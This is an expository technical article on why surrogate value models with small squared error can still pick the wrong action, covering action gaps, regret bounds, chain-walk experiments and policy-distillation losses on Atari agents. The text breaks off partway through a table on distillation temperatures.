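# When a surrogate matches values closely but still gets the chosen action wrong

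## Values, actions and the ways a surrogate is scored

A surrogate is a model that stands in for another model, or for a quantity that would require too much computation to calculate directly. People build surrogates mostly for practical reasons. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) note that a neural-network controller may be too slow for real-time use, too big for a small device, or too opaque for a job like flight control. A decision tree with a few hundred parameters can then replace the network, or serve as a readable account of what it does.

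Many surrogates come from distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A reward model scores a language model's answers so developers can select among them or train on the scores. Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that estimates some quantity from a network's internal activations.

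These surrogates all produce numbers, and researchers often grade them by how close the numbers are to the target. But people mostly use them to make a choice, such as which move to play, which answer to send, or whether to stop an agent. That choice depends on how a few numbers compare within one situation, and those comparisons can be wrong even when the average error over thousands of situations is tiny. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act, has the clearest vocabulary for this problem.

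### States, actions and values

The mountain car is an old benchmark in which an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach a hilltop. Its state is its position and velocity. Its possible actions at each time step are to push left, push right or do nothing. It loses one point for every step before it reaches the top. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

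The return is the sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the car follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the car takes action a in state s, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the two definitions as

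V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The greedy action is the one with the highest action value. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses "action gap" to mean the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A state is a near tie for a given surrogate when the gap is about the same size as or smaller than the surrogate's error.

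In the mountain car, most gaps between the values of actions are small because one push in the wrong direction, followed by good driving, typically wastes a few steps at most. By contrast, a car on the valley floor can need over a hundred more steps to reach the summit than a car just below it.

### The part of a value that every action shares

The difference between an action value and the state value is the advantage, A(s,a), so that

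Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a).

When the policy always takes the best action, that action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages. The action gap is how far the second-best action's advantage falls below zero. V(s) measures how good the state s is. It is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't affect which action is chosen.

For a known policy the split is unique. A network that outputs only Q leaves it open: as Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, one can add a constant to V, subtract it from A and get the same Q. Their preferred remedy is to centre the advantages on their mean over the actions, and the same device helps in scoring a surrogate. Write m for the mean of the K true action values in a state, and m̂ for the mean of the surrogate's values Q̂. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in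 *Agents' Last Doubt*, split the squared error in that state as

Σₐ (Q̂ₐ − Qₐ)² = K(m̂ − m)² + Σₐ [(Q̂ₐ − m̂) − (Qₐ − m)]².

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The term with K is the error in the level that all the actions share, and the remaining sum is the error in the contrasts between them. Adding 50 to every value in the state changes the level error a great deal but not the chosen action, because only an error in the contrasts can change which action has the highest value.

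The variance of the true values splits in the same way. Over all states and actions, it equals the variance of m between states plus the average variance within states. If the part between states is 10,000 times the part within them, a surrogate that gets every level right but treats all actions as equal accounts for 99.99 percent of the variance. Learning how actions differ would then reduce the squared error by almost nothing, though training with other losses can shift that balance.

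Some real problems seem to be this lopsided. Wang, Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Seaquest and found an average action gap of about 0.04 in states whose average value was about 15, or roughly a quarter of one percent. This compares the gap with the size of V, not with its variation between states, but the two are probably similar in a game where scores vary widely. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) still describes gaps in deep reinforcement learning as often quite small. It reports a relative action gap, the gap divided by the absolute value of the average Q, because raw gaps are hard to compare between networks that produce values on different scales.

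Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence that a training loss can track the quality of decisions only loosely. They trained a controller for a language-model agent that uses software tools. At each decision point, the controller estimates what would follow if the agent asked the user, searched for information, made a reversible change or made an irreversible one. Its training loss combined squared error with a term for the order of the actions. Across 120 runs, the median within-run correlation between the loss and the quality of the choices was −0.08, whereas it would be strongly negative if choices reliably improved as the loss fell. In 36 runs, the choices improved between the first and last evaluations while the loss rose. Some of this mismatch must be due to noise in the labels used to judge the choices, since repeating the labelling procedure changed the best action at 345 of 725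 decision points.

### Four states and three surrogates

In a small example, four states have values V = 20, 60, 100 and 140. Each state offers two actions, one worth V and the other worth V − 0.4, so the action gap is 0.4 in every state.

Surrogate 1 predicts V − 0.3 for the better action and V − 0.1 for the worse one, so it reverses their order in every state. Surrogate 2 adds 10 to every true value, which keeps the order. Surrogate 3 predicts V − 0.2 for both actions.

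Value error here means the root mean squared error over the eight action values. Agreement is the share of states in which the same action is best under both the surrogate's values and the true values. Regret is the value lost by taking the surrogate's choice instead of the best action.

| Surrogate | Predictions (better, worse) | Value error | Agreement | Regret per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
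| 1, reversed | V − 0.3, V − 0.1 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 2, shifted | V + 10, V + 9.6 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 3, flat | V − 0.2, V − 0.2 | 0.2 | 50%, by coin toss | 0.2 |

R-squared, the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain, makes the problem worse. The eight true values have a mean of 79.8, and their squared distances from it add up to 16,000.32, of which 16,000 comes from differences between states and only 0.32 from differences between actions. The reversed surrogate has a summed squared error of 8 × 0.3² = 0.72, which gives an R-squared of 1 − 0.72/16,000.32, or about 0.99996. The shifted surrogate has a summed squared error of 800 and an R-squared of 0.95. Anyone choosing between them by squared error or R-squared would pick the reversed surrogate, which gets the action wrong in every state.

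The flat surrogate has the smallest error of the three but carries no information about the actions. It predicts the average of the two values in each state, which is the best possible prediction for a model that gives both actions the same value. A surrogate that reproduces the 0.4 difference exactly but sets every state value one percent too low chooses the correct action in every state. Its errors in the four states are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, so its mean squared error is 0.84, which is 21 times that of the flat surrogate.

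### The half-gap rule

If a surrogate's value for every action in a state is off by less than half the action gap, its greedy action in that state is correct.

The proof takes one line. Let g be the gap, a* the best action and b any other action, so that Q(a*) ≥ Q(b) + g. If every error is smaller than g/2, then

Q̂(a*) > Q(a*) − g/2 ≥ Q(b) + g/2 > Q̂(b),

and a* still comes out above every rival. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for two actions as a step towards explaining why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) has the version for any number of actions: once the largest error anywhere falls below half the smallest gap, a greedy agent never takes a suboptimal action again.

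According to *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026), a disturbance of size Λ can change the greedy action only in states where the gap between the best and second-best action values is at most 2Λ. So if we know a surrogate's largest error and the distribution of gaps, we know that the share of wrong choices is at most the share of states with gaps up to twice that error.

In the four-state example, half the gap is 0.2. The flat surrogate is off by exactly 0.2 and produces ties, so the rule must require an error strictly less than half the gap. The shifted surrogate's error is fifty times this limit, yet it still chooses correctly because the rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Liu and colleagues prove a version that covers this case by bounding errors in the differences between values instead of errors in the values themselves. If the surrogate's estimate of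 the difference between the best action and each rival is off by at most ε, the regret is at most ε, and a gap larger than ε guarantees the right choice. For the shifted surrogate, ε is zero. For the reversed surrogate, the true difference is 0.4 and the predicted difference is −0.2, so ε is 0.6 and the actual regret of 0.4 is within the bound.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires a bound on the error in each state, and published errors are averages. For example, a root mean squared error of 0.1 over 1,000 values can come from 999 perfect predictions and one that is off by 3.2.

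The pattern of errors within a state also matters. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that errors that average zero still cause wrong choices when the gap is small, because the greedy rule takes the maximum of noisy numbers. If the errors on the two actions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the gap is 0.4, the surrogate picks the worse action about 17 percent of the time. The reversed surrogate has the same value error of 0.3 but picks the worse action every time.

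The size of the gap also doesn't limit how bad the resulting policy can be relative to the alternatives. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that can eat cake, which gives an immediate reward but risks a permanently bad state, or abstain. Abstaining is better by ε. However small ε is, an estimate that is off by ε can produce an agent that always eats, which is the worst policy available. When ε is tiny, the worst policy may not be much worse than the best one, so a count of wrong choices needs to be accompanied by some measure of how much value those choices lose.

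### What each metric leaves out

Root mean squared error does not reflect where errors occur. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this on world models, which predict the next state of an environment so that a planner can test actions without taking them. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Half of the twelve numbers describing the state were irrelevant to the task, such as the position of a wandering distractor object. Two models had total errors that differed by one percent, but one reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes and the other in 37 percent, because the first model's errors were in the irrelevant numbers and most of the second's were in the relevant ones. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers alone.

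The experimenters had planted the noise in 48 of those models, so they knew which numbers mattered. When they estimated relevance from a learned model instead, they reported a negative result. The study is therefore good evidence that total error can mislead, but much weaker evidence that a practitioner can correct the problem.

"Value error" can also refer to two measurements. One compares predicted values with true ones, as in the table above. Dahlin and colleagues instead run the teacher and the student from the same starting states, record the return each achieves, and take the root mean squared difference divided by the largest absolute value. This measure reflects the student's actions, but because it squares the difference, it penalises a student as much for doing better than its teacher as for doing worse.

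R-squared has the same weakness as squared error, and it also depends on how varied the test states are. When the reversed surrogate is scored on a single state, its R-squared drops from 0.99996 to −1.25, even though its predictions haven't changed. The flat surrogate scores exactly zero on that state, which fairly reflects its lack of information about which action is better. A high R-squared over a wide range of states may reflect little more than an ability to tell good states from bad ones.

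Agreement avoids both problems because it compares only the top actions. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) defines it for classifiers as the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top label. Two competent models will often agree because both are right. To control for this, the paper measures how often the original teacher agrees with another student, distilled by the same procedure from an independently trained teacher. Only agreement beyond that baseline shows that the student has copied its own teacher. Perfect agreement is rare. In experiments on self-distillation, where the student has the same design as the teacher, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100 percent.

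What agreement leaves out is the price of each mistake. Picture ten states, nine with a gap of 0.01 and one with a gap of 5. A surrogate that errs in the nine near ties has an agreement of 10 percent and loses 0.09 in total. A surrogate that errs only in the remaining state has an agreement of 90 percent and loses 5. Cost-weighted disagreement corrects for this by multiplying each wrong choice by the value it gives up. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, use it as a training loss for policies. For n states and two actions it is

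(1/n) Σᵢ g(sᵢ) · 1[the policy's action in sᵢ differs from the greedy action],

where g(sᵢ) is the estimated action gap and the bracket counts 1 when the actions differ and 0 otherwise. With more actions, the weight is the difference in value between the greedy action and the one the policy took. They warn that the unweighted count can lead to surprisingly bad policies, above all when the student is too simple to match the teacher everywhere and some mistakes are unavoidable. The weights come from estimated values, though. If the teacher wrongly rates two actions as equal, an expensive mistake between them costs nothing on this measure.

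Rank correlation measures agreement over the whole order of the actions, not just the top. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Swapping the two worst actions lowers tau as much as swapping the two best, and the sizes of the gaps don't affect it. Computing tau within each state can also give a very different result from computing it over all the values pooled. Within each state, the reversed surrogate has a tau of −1, the lowest possible. Pooled over the eight values, its tau is 0.71, because 24 of the 28 pairs compare actions from different states, and both models order those pairs the same way. With a hundred such states, spaced just as widely, the pooled figure would be 0.99.

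Many policies, including language models, output a probability for each action. The usual way to compare two such policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's distribution p to the student's distribution q, which is the sum of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) over the actions. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as the student gives low probability to actions that are likely under the teacher. Action values must first be converted to probabilities, commonly in proportion to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best action. A constant added to every value in a state cancels out, so the shifted surrogate scores zero. The reversed surrogate scores 0.04 at a temperature of 1 and 2.0 at a temperature of 0.1, so a score is hard to interpret without the temperature. KL divergence, too, does not measure how much value a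 wrong choice loses.

Regret measures the value lost by following the surrogate. For one decision, it is Q(s,a*) − Q(s,â), where a* is the best action and â is the surrogate's choice. For a whole policy, Farahmand defines it as the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy in use, averaged over starting states. This definition also accounts for where a wrong action leads and how often the agent repeats it. Both forms require the true values, or enough trial runs to estimate them, and both depend on which states are included in the average.

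Regret also doesn't reflect the level of the predictions, which matters for some uses. Suppose an overseer wants to halt the agent whenever the value of its position falls below 25. In the state worth 20, the reversed surrogate predicts 19.7 and 19.9, so the overseer halts the agent. The shifted surrogate has no regret in any state, but it predicts 30 and 29.6, so the agent continues.

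## A 500-state chain walk: what a wrong action costs

In a chain walk, an agent occupies one of a row of states and chooses left or right at each step. Some states give a reward, and the result of each move is partly random. Farahmand used a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95. This problem has only 1,000 action values, so one can compute the true values and compare a surrogate's value error directly with its regret.

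The surrogate in this experiment was an unfinished calculation. Value iteration starts from arbitrary action values and improves them in repeated sweeps. Each sweep replaces every estimate with

Qₖ₊₁(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max_b Qₖ(s′,b)],

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state s′. A sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the largest error after k sweeps is at most 0.95^k times the original one.

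At each iteration, Farahmand recorded the largest error and the greedy policy's average regret over starting states. After k iterations, the error had fallen like 0.95^k, as expected, and the regret approximately like 0.95^(1.85k). At these rates, a hundred iterations cut the error by a factor of about 170 and the regret by a factor of about 13,000. Earlier theory had guaranteed only that the regret would shrink as fast as the error.

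### Why a large error can do little harm

The half-gap rule explains much of the difference. In states with large gaps, the greedy action becomes correct early, while the values are still far off, and further accuracy can't improve the choice. The states that remain wrong have small gaps, so a wrong choice there loses little. As the sweeps continue, wrong choices become rarer and each loses less, and regret depends on the product of their frequency and the loss from each.

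Some of the error probably never affected the choice of action. If the estimates start at zero, then after k sweeps they include only the rewards from the next k steps. The missing rewards are likely to be similar whichever way the agent moves first, so much of the error is common to both actions.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) makes a related point about agents that learn from noisy experience. An agent rarely picks the wrong action when the gap between action values is much larger than the noise in its estimates. If the gap is much smaller than the noise, it often picks the wrong action but loses almost nothing. The policy suffers only when the gap and the noise are of similar size.

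This is easy to calculate for two actions whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The expected regret is the gap times the chance of a wrong choice:

| Action gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 47% | 0.05σ |
| 0.5σ | 36% | 0.18σ |
| σ | 24% | 0.24σ |
| 2σ | 8% | 0.16σ |
| 4σ | 0.2% | 0.01σ |

The peak is at a gap of about 1.06σ.

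But real estimates are often not independent, because an action's estimated value includes the estimated value of the state it leads to. Errors therefore spread from state to state. Fox and colleagues warn that an action can look best despite being much worse than the alternative if it leads to a region where the estimates are badly biased. A large gap between the actions' true values does not prevent the wrong choice in that case.

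### How common small gaps are

To turn the argument into a theorem, Farahmand needed an assumption about how often small gaps occur. Let g(X) be the action gap in a state X, drawn from the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. The action-gap condition is

P(0 < g(X) ≤ t) ≤ c · t^ζ for every t > 0,

where c is a positive constant and ζ (zeta) is at least 0. The larger ζ is, the faster small gaps become rare as t approaches zero. The condition leaves out exact ties because either action is then a correct choice.

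With c = 1 and ζ = 0, the condition holds for every problem, since no probability exceeds 1. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of the states have gaps of at most 0.1 and a hundredth have gaps of at most 0.01, so the condition holds with c = 1 and ζ = 1. If no positive gap is smaller than some minimum, the condition holds for any ζ, provided c is large enough.

Farahmand's Theorem 1 applies to problems with two actions. If ε is the surrogate's largest error over all states and actions, then

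regret ≤ 2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ).

C is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how far an agent can stray from the states that the optimal policy visits. The bound on regret is proportional to the error when ζ = 0 and to the square of the error when ζ = 1, in which case halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

The exponent of 1.85 in the chain walk would correspond to a ζ of about 0.85. Farahmand also plotted the distribution of gaps in the chain and found few near zero, but did not estimate ζ from it, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

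### The proof, step by step

Let F(s) be the total loss from state s when the agent follows the surrogate's greedy policy instead of the optimal one. Write Q* for the true action values under optimal play, a* for the best action and â for the surrogate's choice. The loss splits into two parts:

F(s) = [Q*(s,a*) − Q*(s,â)] + γ E[F(s′)].

The bracketed term is the regret from this decision if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. The other term is the discounted loss from all its later decisions.

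By the half-gap rule, the surrogate can choose the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2ε, so a wrong choice loses at most 2ε.

The action-gap condition, with t = 2ε, limits how common those states are: their share is at most c(2ε)^ζ. The average regret per decision is therefore at most

2ε · c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

Without the condition, the argument would have to allow for a loss of 2ε in every state.

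We can split F(s′) in the same way, then the loss from the state after that, and so on. The total loss is therefore the sum of the regrets from all decisions, with the decision m steps ahead weighted by γ^m. If the agent always encountered states in the same proportions as the optimal policy does, this sum would be at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ)/(1 − γ).

But the agent follows the surrogate, and a few wrong moves may take it to states that the optimal policy rarely visits, where small gaps could be common without violating the condition. The concentrability coefficient C accounts for this. For each policy and each number of steps m, we find the largest ratio, over all states, of a state's probability after m steps to its long-run probability under the optimal policy. We then multiply each ratio by γ^m and sum over all m. C is the largest sum that any policy can produce.

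If every ratio is 1, C equals 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at the chain walk's discount factor. If the largest ratio is 50 at every step, C is 1,000. If some policy can reach a state that the optimal policy never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

### When only the average error is known

Theorem 1 also has a version for a surrogate whose root mean squared error is known but whose largest error isn't. The exponent on the error then drops from 1 + ζ to 2(1 + ζ)/(2 + ζ). The new exponent is 1 when ζ = 0 and 4/3 when ζ = 1, and it stays below 2 for any ζ.

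The exponent is weaker because the average error can be small even when a few states have large errors. If the root mean squared error is e, errors larger than t can occur in up to a fraction (e/t)² of cases. The surrogate can choose wrongly in those states even if every gap is large.

Here are the bounds on regret with c = 1 and C = 20:

| Error | Largest error known, ζ = 0 | Largest error known, ζ = 1 | Only root mean squared error known, ζ = 1 |
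|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.00008 | 0.01 |

At an error of 0.001, the bound is more than 100 times weaker when only the average error is known. Published errors are usually averages, so the last column is closer to what a reader can work out.

### How a small loss adds up

The classical bound makes no assumption about gaps. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider a surrogate whose state values are off by at most ε and an agent that uses it to choose actions by looking one step ahead. They prove that the agent's loss from any state is at most

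2γε/(1 − γ).

For a surrogate of action values, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). Farahmand's theorem gives the same bound when ζ = 0, c = 1 and C = 1/(1 − γ).

Their proof starts from the state with the largest total loss, L. The decision there adds at most 2γε, and the loss from the next state can't exceed L, so L ≤ 2γε + γL. Solving for L gives the bound. Singh and Yee interpret it as a loss of about twice the approximation error at every time step.

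Such a loss adds up quickly when the discount factor is close to 1. Imagine a single state with two actions, both of which lead back to it, where one action pays 0.4 less than the other. The action gap is 0.4. A surrogate that undervalues the better action and overvalues the worse one, each by slightly more than 0.2, picks the worse action every time. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses

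0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40.

The agent has lost 3.8 after ten steps and about 25 after a hundred. The total loss is a hundred times the action gap because the gap measures the loss from making the mistake once and then acting optimally, but a fixed error in the surrogate makes the agent repeat the mistake whenever it returns to the same state.

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* say the classical bound is quite likely loose. That seems right for most problems, but the loss in the one-state example essentially reaches the action-value version of the bound, so a better bound needs a further assumption. The action-gap condition helps by limiting how often the agent makes mistakes. If the agent lost 0.4 on one step in a hundred, spread evenly over time, rather than on every step, its total loss would be about 0.4 instead of 40.

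Singh and Yee point out that computing ε requires the true values, which are usually unknown. A substitute is δ, the largest change that another sweep of value iteration would make to the state values, because ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, however, values that would change by only 0.002 may still be wrong by 0.2, which allows a loss of almost 40.

A small loss can also mean complete failure at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. The starting state is then worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Regret depends on the rewards and the discount factor, which may not reflect what the designer cares about.

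### The cake example in numbers

Bellemare and colleagues use the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake to motivate learning rules that widen the action gap. The example also shows that the worst available policy can lose little value. Eating cake gives a reward of 1 and has a one-half chance of sending the agent to a bad state permanently. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. The bad state has a value of −2(1 + ε)/γ whatever the agent does there.

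If V is the value of the state with the cake, the value of eating is

1 + γ[½V − ½ · 2(1 + ε)/γ] = γV/2 − ε,

and the value of abstaining is γV. An agent that always abstains gets V = 0, which is the best possible. Eating once and abstaining afterwards is worth −ε, so the action gap is ε. An agent that always eats has V = γV/2 − ε, which gives

V = −ε/(1 − γ/2).

Since γ is below 1, the denominator is more than one half and the loss is less than 2ε. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is 1.98ε. In the one-state problem, where both actions lead back to the same state, a gap of ε caused a loss of 100ε at the same discount factor. The loss is much smaller here because each cake has a one-half chance of sending the agent to the bad state, where it has no more choices, so the agent eats only two cakes on average.

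The concentrability coefficient is infinite in this example because an optimal agent that starts with the cake never visits the bad state, while the eater has a 50% chance of being there after one step. Theorem 1 therefore gives no bound, even though the actual loss is tiny.

Choosing wrong in this near tie loses little by the teacher's own values, because the reward of 1 almost exactly offsets a one-half chance of a state worth about −2. Someone who had to live with the bad state and got none of the reward would judge the mistake very differently.

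### Choosing which mistakes to make

Farahmand and colleagues tested their warning about unweighted disagreement on a chain of 200 states with a discount factor of 0.99. The reward was 1 in states 10 to 15 and 0.1 in states 180 to 190. They allowed only policies that take one action up to some state and the other action beyond it, and they chose the rewards so that no such policy was optimal.

One method picked the policy that disagreed with the optimal one in the fewest states. It performed poorly, even though the experimenters gave it the exact optimal action values. Its policy matched the optimal one across a large stretch of the chain where the gaps between action values were small, and differed in a smaller stretch where they were large. A method that weighted each disagreement by the gap converged to the best result possible with one switch point, even though it had to estimate the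 values as it went along.

The experimenters then removed the smaller reward, which made a single-switch policy optimal. Using the unweighted count of disagreements now led to a policy with no loss. Counting every disagreement equally did harm only when some disagreement was unavoidable.

### More actions and learned values

*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to a more realistic setting, in which agents learn from a fixed set of data. It proves that regret shrinks at the rate of the estimation error raised to a power that depends on how rare small gaps are. For example, if the error shrinks like 1/√n with n data points and ζ is 1, the regret shrinks like 1/n. In a simulation, regret shrank at almost exactly the predicted rates.

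The paper also shows that strong versions of the gap condition generally hold when the states fit in a finite table. This is because a finite table has a smallest positive gap. But that gap may be tiny, and then the fast rate is of little use until the estimates are extremely accurate.

The analysis in *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* covers any finite number of actions. In deep V-learning, a neural network learns only state values. Researchers have used this method to steer robots through crowds. To score an action, the controller predicts the reward and the next state, then adds the reward to the network's discounted value for the next state.

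The analysis allows for two sources of error in these scores while the network is training. The network may have drifted by up to δ from the frozen copy that supplies its training targets, and the predictions may shift a score by up to η. Together they change the scores by at most Λ = γδ + η. If the share of training states with a gap of at most u is no more than a constant times u^α, the average regret per decision is at most a constant times Λ^(1+α). This is Farahmand's exponent with α in place of ζ. A one-step case in the paper attains this exponent, so no proof could improve it without stronger assumptions.

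However, its version of the condition is harder to satisfy because it applies to the gaps under every frozen copy of the network, not just those under the optimal values, and counts exact ties as small gaps.

More training won't necessarily remove the remaining loss. The paper describes a three-step problem where the only flaw is an error of η in the predicted rewards. The final loss can stay arbitrarily close to 2γη or above it, however long training continues.

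Errors in the final scores add at most 2η times the discounted number of steps in an episode to the finished controller's loss. This part of the bound needs no assumption about gaps. With η = 0.2, a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of at most 50 steps, the added loss is at most 15.8, compared with 40 if the episode never ends.

### Conditions that practice rarely checks

Farahmand's restriction to two actions is probably the least serious limitation. With more actions, choosing the action that a surrogate ranks highest still loses at most 2ε in one decision if the surrogate's errors are all below ε, and the deep V-learning analysis uses this bound.

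The limit on the error in every state is much harder to establish. It was possible in the chain walk because the true values were known for all 500 states. In a large problem, testers can usually compare a surrogate with its target only on a sample of states, which leaves the largest error unknown. They would also need the distribution of true gaps to choose ζ and c.

The match between the test states and the states the surrogate reaches may be the hardest condition to check. Testers often score a surrogate on states its teacher visited, but once the surrogate controls the agent, its own choices determine which states come next. A wrong move in a near tie may lose almost nothing if the agent plays well afterwards, but it can lead to a state unlike any in the test, where the surrogate's next error may be much larger.

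## Atari agents: small action gaps and three ways to train a copy

Farahmand could compute every true action value in the chain walk, but an Atari game played from screen images has far too many possible screens for that. Researchers therefore judge copies of Atari agents mainly by their game scores.

Near ties are common in these games because the agents act so often. A frame lasts 1/60 of a second, and an agent typically chooses an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. Bellemare and colleagues point out that each action therefore has little effect on the game.

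In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the ball takes two seconds to come down, which gives the agent 30 decisions, and the paddle needs 20 of them to get underneath. The agent can stand still for ten decisions and reach the ball in time. Each of those ten barely lowers its expected score, because later moves can make up for the delay. After that, standing still once more loses the ball. So most of the action gaps during the ball's descent are close to zero, and a few are large.

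### Faster decisions, smaller gaps

Suppose a player loses 1 point for every second spent pushing the joystick the wrong way. An agent that makes this mistake for one decision and then plays perfectly loses 1 point if it decides once a second, 0.067 points at 15 decisions a second, and 0.017 at 60. The value of the state hardly changes with the decision rate, but by the half-gap rule, the error limit that guarantees the right choice falls from 0.5 to 0.033 and then to 0.008.

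Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this result, which builds on earlier proofs. Let h be the time between decisions, and let Qₕ(s,a) be the value of holding action a for a time h and then following the policy. Then

Qₕ(s,a) − V(s) = h · [H(s,a) + V(s) · ln γ] + terms that shrink faster than h,

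where H depends on the state and the action but not on h. The term V(s) · ln γ is the same for every action, so the difference between two action values is roughly h times the difference in H. As h approaches zero, all the action values in a state converge to V(s) and become indistinguishable.

The harm from a repeated mistake doesn't shrink similarly. An agent that always pushes the joystick the wrong way loses 1 point per second at any decision rate, because at higher rates each mistake loses the agent fewer points but happens more often.

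One remedy is to learn the advantage divided by h, a ratio that does not vanish as decisions become more frequent. Wiltzer and colleagues show that this is not enough for agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the return. The distributions for different actions also converge, but more slowly than their averages do, so dividing by h works for the averages but is unlikely to work for the distributions. They derived a different scaling and found that it produced better controllers at high decision rates in simulated option trading.

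### Three losses for the same teacher

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways to train a copy of an Atari agent. The teachers were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which take a few recent screen images and output a value for each possible action. DQNs were then a leading method for Atari, and the results are now mostly of historical interest as a record of agent performance. But the comparison is still useful because the teacher, the data and the student's network design were the same for all three losses.

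Each teacher played its game greedily, except for 5 percent of actions, which were random to vary the play. The experimenters stored the screens and the teacher's action values in a memory that held the latest ten hours of play. After every new hour, they trained the student with 10,000 small updates. Each student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half of what its teacher had needed.

For one state, let Q(a) be the teacher's value for action a, Q̂(a) the student's output and a* the teacher's best action. Let p and q be the teacher's and the student's probabilities, with

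p(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/T) and q(a) proportional to exp(Q̂(a)),

where T is the temperature. The three losses, each summed over the recorded states, are

squared error: Σₐ (Q̂(a) − Q(a))²

best action only: −log q(a*)

KL divergence: Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)).

The experimenters tested the students by starting each game from 100 positions that professional human players had reached. This kept a student from doing well just by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. Points the human had already scored did not count. The table shows the average game scores, with each student's percentage of its teacher's score in brackets.

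| Player | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 303.9 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 4,589.8 |
| Student, squared error | 102.9 (33.9%) | 25.7 (99.4%) | 15.3 (94.4%) | 5,607.3 (122.2%) |
| Student, best action only | 235.9 (77.6%) | 26.2 (101.4%) | 15.4 (94.9%) | 6,773.5 (147.6%) |
| Student, KL divergence at T = 0.01 | 287.8 (94.7%) | 26.7 (103.5%) | 16.3 (100.9%) | 7,112.8 (155.0%) |

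In every game, the student trained with KL divergence did best and the one trained with squared error did worst, but the size of the difference varied widely between games. In Breakout, the squared-error student scored only a third as much as its teacher. In Freeway and Pong, all three students came within 6 percent of the teacher's score. Rusu and colleagues describe the teachers in those two games as virtually optimal, which left little room for a student to do better.

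They report that training reduced the squared error, so poor optimisation alone does not explain the weak students. Their explanation is that the greedy action can depend on very small differences in value, to which squared error gives little weight. They expect such differences wherever an agent acts at short time intervals or rewards are rare. The teacher's values also contain errors, which a student that matches every value has to reproduce.

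Training on the best action alone has a different weakness. It treats a single action as correct in each state, even when the teacher's values for two actions are almost equal and their order may be an accident of training. Rusu and colleagues warn that this can amplify the noise in an imperfect teacher. They see KL divergence as a compromise between the other two losses.

### What the temperature does

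Suppose a teacher assigns two actions values of 10.00 and 9.98. A student that predicts 9.99 for both has almost no squared error, but its predictions don't show which action is better. The flat surrogate in the four-state example has the same problem.

With KL divergence, only the difference of 0.02 matters. The teacher's probability for the better action is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.02/T)),

which is about 0.505 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures. The table shows the probability of the better action at each of them, for three sizes of gap.

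| Temperature | Gap of 0.002 | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 | 0.505 | 0.55 |
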